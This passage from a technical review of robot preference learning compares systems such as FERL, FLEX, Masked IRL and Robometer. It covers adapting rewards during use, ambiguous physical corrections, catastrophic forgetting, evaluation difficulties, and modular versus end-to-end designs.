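The reward that captures how a task is done takes a prepared list of positions as input, while the rewards that work from video in a real room measure progress. The available data probably explains this difference. Anyone can label a video as a success or a failure, and progress labels can be derived from the successful videos themselves. Labels for how a task should be done have to come from the person whose preferences are being learned, so collecting more videos from other people does not provide them.

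### Changing the reward during use

With a linear reward, a push can change only the weight on distance from the laptop. A neural reward has no separate parameter for that distance, so one training step on a push changes many parameters. This also changes the reward in situations unrelated to the push, and the robot may lose something it had learned before.

Masked IRL comes closest to adapting its reward during use. The network takes the instruction as an input, so a new instruction changes the reward immediately without changing the network's parameters. But an instruction can only select among rewards that the network has already learned. For any other reward, the owner has to give demonstrations and wait for fine-tuning. According to Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning a large reward model for one task can take about eight hours on a single graphics processor.

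A robot that has a new reward still has to learn how to earn it. FLORA, the motion reward and Robometer all guided policies that improved by trial and error, which took from 20 minutes to an hour and a half on a real arm. That is fast enough for a task the robot can practise overnight, such as opening a microwave, but too slow for responding to everyday corrections, such as when its owner nudges the mug away from the laptop.

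A designer could keep the network fixed and let the owner's pushes adjust only a few weights on its outputs, as FERL does with the features it has learned. Each push is then as quick to process as with a linear reward, but it can only reweight outputs the network already has. If the only output is a progress score, changing its weight will not make the robot move the mug away from the laptop.

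## What existing systems combine and why combining everything is hard

Putting a few adjustable weights on top of a fixed network would combine quick updates with learned features, but a household robot needs other abilities too. The table compares eight systems on seven abilities. "No" means the researchers neither built nor tested the ability in the system's own paper, and "partly" means they covered a limited version of it.

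| System | Updates during use | Task-level preferences | Motion-level preferences | Learns new features | Works from images | Carries over between tasks | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction learner, Losey and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 22, assigned goals |
| DemPref, Palan and colleagues | Partly, while the person teaches | No | Yes | No | No | Partly, rearranged scenes | 15, assigned goal |
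| Cooperative robot, van der Spaa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, new trips | 24, own choice |
| Exercise observer, Woodworth | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, one menu of exercises | 4, own choice |
| *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) | Yes, with pauses for lessons | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 12, assigned features, simulated arm |
| FLEX | Yes, in simulation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, new objects | 12, assigned goals, simulated arm |
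| Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues | Partly, by a new instruction | No | Yes | Partly, in training | No | Partly, new preferences and layouts | 2 experts gave demonstrations |
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly, in training | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the eight systems in the table learns both kinds of preference. Five learn how the owner wants the robot to move, two learn which steps the owner wants it to take, and Robometer learns neither, because it measures progress and success. Robometer is also the only one that works from images, so none of the eight learns an owner's preferences from a camera.

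The two systems designed to carry knowledge between tasks, Woodworth's observer and Robometer, are the only two that do not update during use. This is probably because both need evidence from many situations to find what those situations have in common, while the quickest learners in the table estimate a few weights for one task.

An engineer could try to fill the gaps by combining several systems. Van der Spaa and colleagues' learner would choose the steps, Losey and colleagues' learner would adjust the motion, FLEX would supply features, and a vision system would find the objects. But each learner treats a correction as evidence about the one thing it can change, so the combined robot would also have to work out which of them should learn from a given push.

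### One push, four possible causes

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee to a table with a laptop on the right and papers beside it. It plans to keep the mug 20 cm from the laptop. The owner pushes the mug 15 cm to the left. At least four mistakes could have led to this push, and each needs a different repair.

| What was wrong | Right repair | Result if the robot only learns to avoid the laptop more |
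|---|---|---|
| The weight on closeness to the laptop | Change the weight | The robot does what the owner wants |
| There was no feature for the papers | Learn the feature | It avoids the papers only while they lie beside a laptop |
| The vision system put the laptop in the wrong place | Correct the position | It keeps too far from every laptop it locates correctly |
| The owner wanted the mug on a shelf to the left | Change the destination | It takes a longer route to the wrong place |

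The vision error is especially harmful because the robot's estimate of the preference was right to begin with. Suppose the vision system places the laptop 15 cm too far to the right. The mug then passes 5 cm from the real laptop, and the owner's push restores the 20 cm that the owner wants. But the robot measures an increase from 20 to 35 cm, so it learns to keep 35 cm away. If the vision system makes this error every other day and the owner corrects the robot each time, its estimate will hover around 27.5 cm. The mug will then pass either 12.5 or 27.5 cm from the laptop instead of the 20 cm the owner wants.

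Before changing any weights, FERL and related methods check whether the known features explain a push. The push passes this check in all four cases because it increases the measured distance from the laptop. As Ngui and colleagues point out, a robot can fit a correction while learning the wrong explanation for it.

Further evidence can rule out some of the causes. If the owner says "not so close to the laptop", the papers and the shelf become unlikely, but the robot still can't distinguish a wrong weight from a wrong position. It could check the position by showing the owner its estimate of where the laptop is. Ngui and colleagues' method, in which the person rearranges a virtual scene, could show whether the owner was reacting to the laptop or the papers. If the person moves an object only until the robot's motion becomes acceptable, the edit also shows how strongly the person holds the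 preference relative to avoiding a detour. Li and colleagues' method of interpreting several pushes together might identify the shelf as the cause if the owner kept pushing in that direction.

Collecting this evidence takes up the owner's time. Distinguishing four equally likely causes requires two bits of information, so the robot would need to ask at least two yes-or-no questions after every push, even if the owner always answered correctly. If it asked nothing, ten pushes would leave 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of causes. The robot would have to discard nearly all of them, perhaps including the right one.

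The owner may not know the cause either. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, cites research in which people became worse at teaching a robot when they could watch its attempts but not see how it made decisions. Some groups of people are also more likely to blame themselves than the robot when it fails. An owner who thinks their push was clumsy will probably push again, which repeats the misleading evidence and leaves the vision error uncorrected. Gombolay recommends models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but adds that the same kind of explanation helps some users and hinders others.

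### A few corrections a day

An owner who corrects the robot three times a day provides about 1,100 corrections a year. According to Hwang and colleagues, learning a single reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of answers. Adapting a network that already has general knowledge can also take a lot of data. Liang and colleagues raised Robometer's score for ranking attempts from 0.44 to 0.80 by fine-tuning it on 11,000 successful and failed robot attempts. The owner would need about ten years to provide that many examples.

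A robot can learn from a few corrections if it considers only a small set of possible rewards, so most systems that update during use learn only a few weights on known features. Mehta and Losey object that known features help only when they cover what the person wants.

Data from other people can reduce what each owner has to teach. Gombolay describes Multi-Style Reward Distillation, which learns from several people doing the same task in different ways. One network learns the part of the reward they share, and others learn the part specific to each style. A later version, FLAIR, can add new people one at a time. In tests with a physical table tennis robot, it matched people's wishes better than models trained separately for each user.

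Designers can also prepare a short list of complete reward functions and have the robot choose among them based on the owner's pushes. Losey and colleagues describe earlier research that did this and regard it as a simplified form of their own method. Both approaches work best for owners whose preferences resemble those of earlier users. If an owner wants something unusual, the robot will either settle on the nearest available preference or need much more teaching.

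### Learning one thing and forgetting another

A network can also lose what it has already learned. Suppose a correction lowers the reward for holding the mug near a laptop. To a first approximation, one training step with learning rate α also changes the reward in any other state s′ by

change in r(s′) ≈ −α g(s) · g(s′)

where g(s) lists how strongly each parameter affects the reward in the corrected state s. In an invented network with two parameters, g is (1, 2) near the laptop and (2, 1) near the stove. With α at 0.1, the step lowers the laptop reward by 0.5 and the stove reward by 0.4, although nobody said anything about the stove. If each reward had its own parameter, the two lists would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), their product would be zero, and the stove reward would stay the same.

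Researchers call the loss of earlier skills through such changes catastrophic forgetting. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in robots that learned several assembly tasks one after another. A large pretrained model proposed each movement, a small network called the actor refined it, and a second network, the critic, estimated how well an action would turn out. In simulation, the robots learned to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut, in four different orders.

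| Method | Average success while learning a task | Success on all tasks at the end | Loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on the current task | 81.9% | 68.5% | 40.9 |
| Penalise changes to the actor's parameters | 59.3% | 60.3% | 22.4 |
| Keep practising on stored attempts at old tasks | 83.3% | 62.6% | 51.6 |
| ACCRUE | 82.3% | 91.7% | 6.8 |

The last column compares the robot's success on each earlier task just after learning it with its success on that task at the end of the sequence. Training only on the current task left the robot no better overall than the pretrained model, which succeeded 68.7% of the time without this practice. Penalising changes to the parameters reduced forgetting but also made new tasks harder to learn.

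ACCRUE stores the last 100 attempts at each finished task in this experiment. Before the next task begins, it records what the current actor would do in each stored situation. During training, it minimises

loss = loss on the current task + λ × average of ‖new action − recorded action‖²

so the actor learns the new task while continuing to act as before in the old situations. The method that kept practising on stored attempts also had 100 per task, but it used the critic to decide how to change the actor's behaviour in them. Kim and colleagues argue that so few attempts are not enough for the critic to judge old tasks reliably, so its errors gradually damage behaviour that had been working. Storing more is not always better. In a separate test, the loss on earlier tasks was 19.2 points with 10 stored attempts per task, 6.2 with 100 and 8.3 with 200.

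On a real arm, ACCRUE learned one sequence of three tasks and another of five. After each new task, the arm still succeeded at every earlier task in at least 18 of 20 trials. ACCRUE also needed 31% to 68.5% less practice time for the later tasks than training from scratch. Kim and colleagues did not run the other continual learning methods on the real arm, so these results don't show whether ACCRUE forgets less than they do.

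Changing the training procedure can also reduce forgetting. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement fine-tuning. In the reinforcement method, the robot's model proposes eight short sequences of actions for each recorded scene. Each sequence is scored by how close it is to the demonstration, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Reinforcement fine-tuning may disturb existing skills less because it adjusts the model's own proposals. Both methods kept five demonstrations of each old task for rehearsal.

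Across four sets of simulated tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 15.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.3 points with reinforcement fine-tuning. With a real arm that learned four tasks, it fell by 18.3 and 6.1 points. On long tasks, the loss was 12.8 points even with reinforcement fine-tuning.

These experiments measured whether robots could still complete a task, not whether they retained anyone's preferences. Forgetting a preference is harder to detect, because a robot that has forgotten to avoid the laptop will still deliver the coffee. Kim and colleagues also told the learner when one task ended and the next began, but an owner's preferences can change without the robot being told. If an owner no longer minds the mug passing near the laptop, a robot trained to preserve its earlier behaviour will keep making the detour. The robot therefore has to infer which earlier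 behaviours the owner still wants before it can preserve them.

### Keeping up with the person's hand

Losey and colleagues' robot has at most a few seconds to respond to a push, but some of the other parts are much slower. FLEX, for example, needs at least 15 language-model queries to process one spoken correction when it has five features and adds a sixth. According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, it uses two queries to add the feature, one to infer the purpose of the correction, one per feature to consider generalising it, and one per feature to decide whether to keep it. If the queries ran one after another and took a second each, an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second would travel three metres in the meantime. Some queries could run at the same time, but FLEX has to finish adding a feature before it can generalise or remove it.

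A robot that combines existing systems could run its parts at different speeds. The arm's controller would respond immediately to the person's hand. Losey and colleagues list several simple responses, including stopping, going slack, moving with the push and changing the timing of the planned path. The robot could then update its weights within a second or so, while the language model and the larger networks kept running in the background.

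Fast and slow parts are hard to combine when a slow part contradicts a fast one. Suppose the robot raises the penalty for being near the laptop immediately after the push, but ten seconds later its vision system corrects its estimate of where the laptop was. The robot then has to undo the increase, so it must have stored the push together with its estimate of the scene at the time. Undoing the increase may also change the arm's path when nobody is touching it, which would probably make the robot harder to predict.

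### Why the scores cannot be compared

The published scores do not show which of the eight systems learns preferences best, because they measure different things. Losey and colleagues report regret and human effort, van der Spaa and colleagues count correct actions, and Liang and colleagues measure how well their model ranks attempts. Hwang and colleagues measure how often the learned reward ranks the better of two trajectories higher, which is easier when the two are very different.

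Even scores on the same scale can have different meanings. FLEX's researchers use a normalised reward:

score = (robot's reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

Suppose the robot's path has a reward of −4 and the best path has −2. If the worst possible path has −10, the robot scores 0.75. If rearranging the table makes a path with −42 possible, the same behaviour scores 0.95. Scores from two studies can therefore be used to compare how much the robots learned only if both studies use the same scenes and reference paths.

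Results also depend on whether the participants are real or simulated. Simulated people often make errors according to the same noisily rational model that the algorithm assumes, which gives the algorithm an advantage it may not have in a home. Gombolay criticises researchers for treating people as "oracles", and notes that what people say they are doing often differs from what they do. Real people are also less consistent teachers. Baraka and colleagues point out that a person may give a robot conflicting feedback on similar actions, depending on how attentive the person is.

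Most studies with real people assign each participant a preference so that the researchers can measure how accurately the robot infers it. Van der Spaa and colleagues and Woodworth let people choose for themselves, which is closer to ordinary use, but the researchers could compare the robot's predictions only with what people did, not with what they wanted. Neither design directly measures how well a robot learns a preference that a person actually holds.

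The studies were also short. Each participant in the FLEX study spent an hour with three methods and gave five corrections per method. Woodworth's, the longest study in the table that involved people, lasted five days. None of these studies was long enough to show whether owners get tired of teaching the robot or whether it still respects a preference months later.

Testing a combined robot would require even more people. Five parts that can each be switched on or off give 32 versions of the robot, and testing each version with a separate group of 12 people would take 384 participants. Researchers could use fewer by testing only the most informative versions or by having each person try several, but experience with one version might affect how people teach the next. Without comparing versions, researchers could not tell from a good overall result which parts helped or whether two of them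 interfered with each other.

### Separate parts or one network

A modular robot has separate parts for seeing objects, choosing steps, learning weights and planning motions, and these parts exchange defined information. Woodworth proposed a modular architecture for a home robot that assists with occupational therapy. It has distinct specification and deployment phases and a separate model of the user and the context. Woodworth then divided the parts that did not yet exist into smaller research problems, including inferring preferences from observation. The study with four people tested a solution to that problem alone, so it provides no evidence about how well the whole architecture would work.

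The main advantage of a modular design is that an owner's few corrections only have to adjust a small part of the robot. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* found that teaching a missing feature separately worked better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations. Separate parts also make some errors easier to find. If the robot displays its list of objects and the laptop is missing from it, the owner knows that the weights didn't cause the error. A robot can also keep a separate network for each task. When Kim and colleagues did this, the final success rate was 91.9%, about the same as ACCRUE's, but every task required storing another network.

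A modular design can fail because each part depends on what the others pass to it. If four parts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. A part may also discard something that a later part needs. For example, a vision system might assign a 60% probability to an object being a laptop and 40% to it being a book, but report only "laptop". If it passed on both probabilities, the robot could ask about the object or keep its distance until it had more information, but every later part would have to work with probabilities.

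In an end-to-end design, one network learns to map camera images to a reward or an action, so no designer has to decide in advance what information to pass on. Of the systems in the table, Robometer provides the strongest evidence for this approach. When a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, Robometer's estimate of progress fell sharply, although nobody had written a feature for dropping things. It also detected failures in new scenes better than the best earlier model, with an average F1 score of 0.81 against 0.74 (F1 penalises both missed failures and false alarms).

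Much of this ability comes from the large pretrained vision-language model that Robometer starts from. Replacing it with a smaller network without that pretraining, trained on the same robot data, lowered the score for ranking attempts from 0.64 to 0.01. Separate hand-designed parts could hardly contain as much general knowledge of what objects and actions look like.

Backpropagation, the standard way to train an end-to-end network, changes each parameter according to how strongly it affects the error, but a parameter can have a strong effect without being the source of the error. If the owner pushed the robot away from a misplaced laptop once, training would change both the network's perception of the laptop and the weight it gives to distance from the laptop. The network could learn to separate the two from thousands of varied examples, but one owner will not provide that many.

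Baraka and colleagues argue that pretraining will never be enough, because robots will always need to adjust to their users' preferences to some degree. They worry that the search for a general-purpose robot trained on massive datasets is drawing attention away from robots that learn through interaction. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* adds that more data has not yet improved robot learning as reliably as it has improved language and vision models, largely because physical data is expensive to collect. This could change as datasets grow.

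For learning personal preferences, the evidence currently favours a mixed design, in which large pretrained networks recognise objects and judge success while a small separate part learns what the owner wants. ACCRUE is similar in that its small actor and critic receive visual features from a fixed encoder. When Kim and colleagues replaced this encoder with one that was updated after every task, the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.7 to 11.3 points. The replacement was also a different kind of encoder, so the updates may not explain the whole increase.

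A preference learner would probably face the same problem. If a manufacturer updated the vision network and its outputs changed meaning, the owner's weights would apply to the wrong features. The manufacturer would have to keep the old outputs available or translate the weights, or the owner would have to teach the robot again. Nobody has yet compared a mixed design with an end-to-end one on the preferences of the same owners, so the evidence for the mixed design comes from experiments that tested its parts separately.
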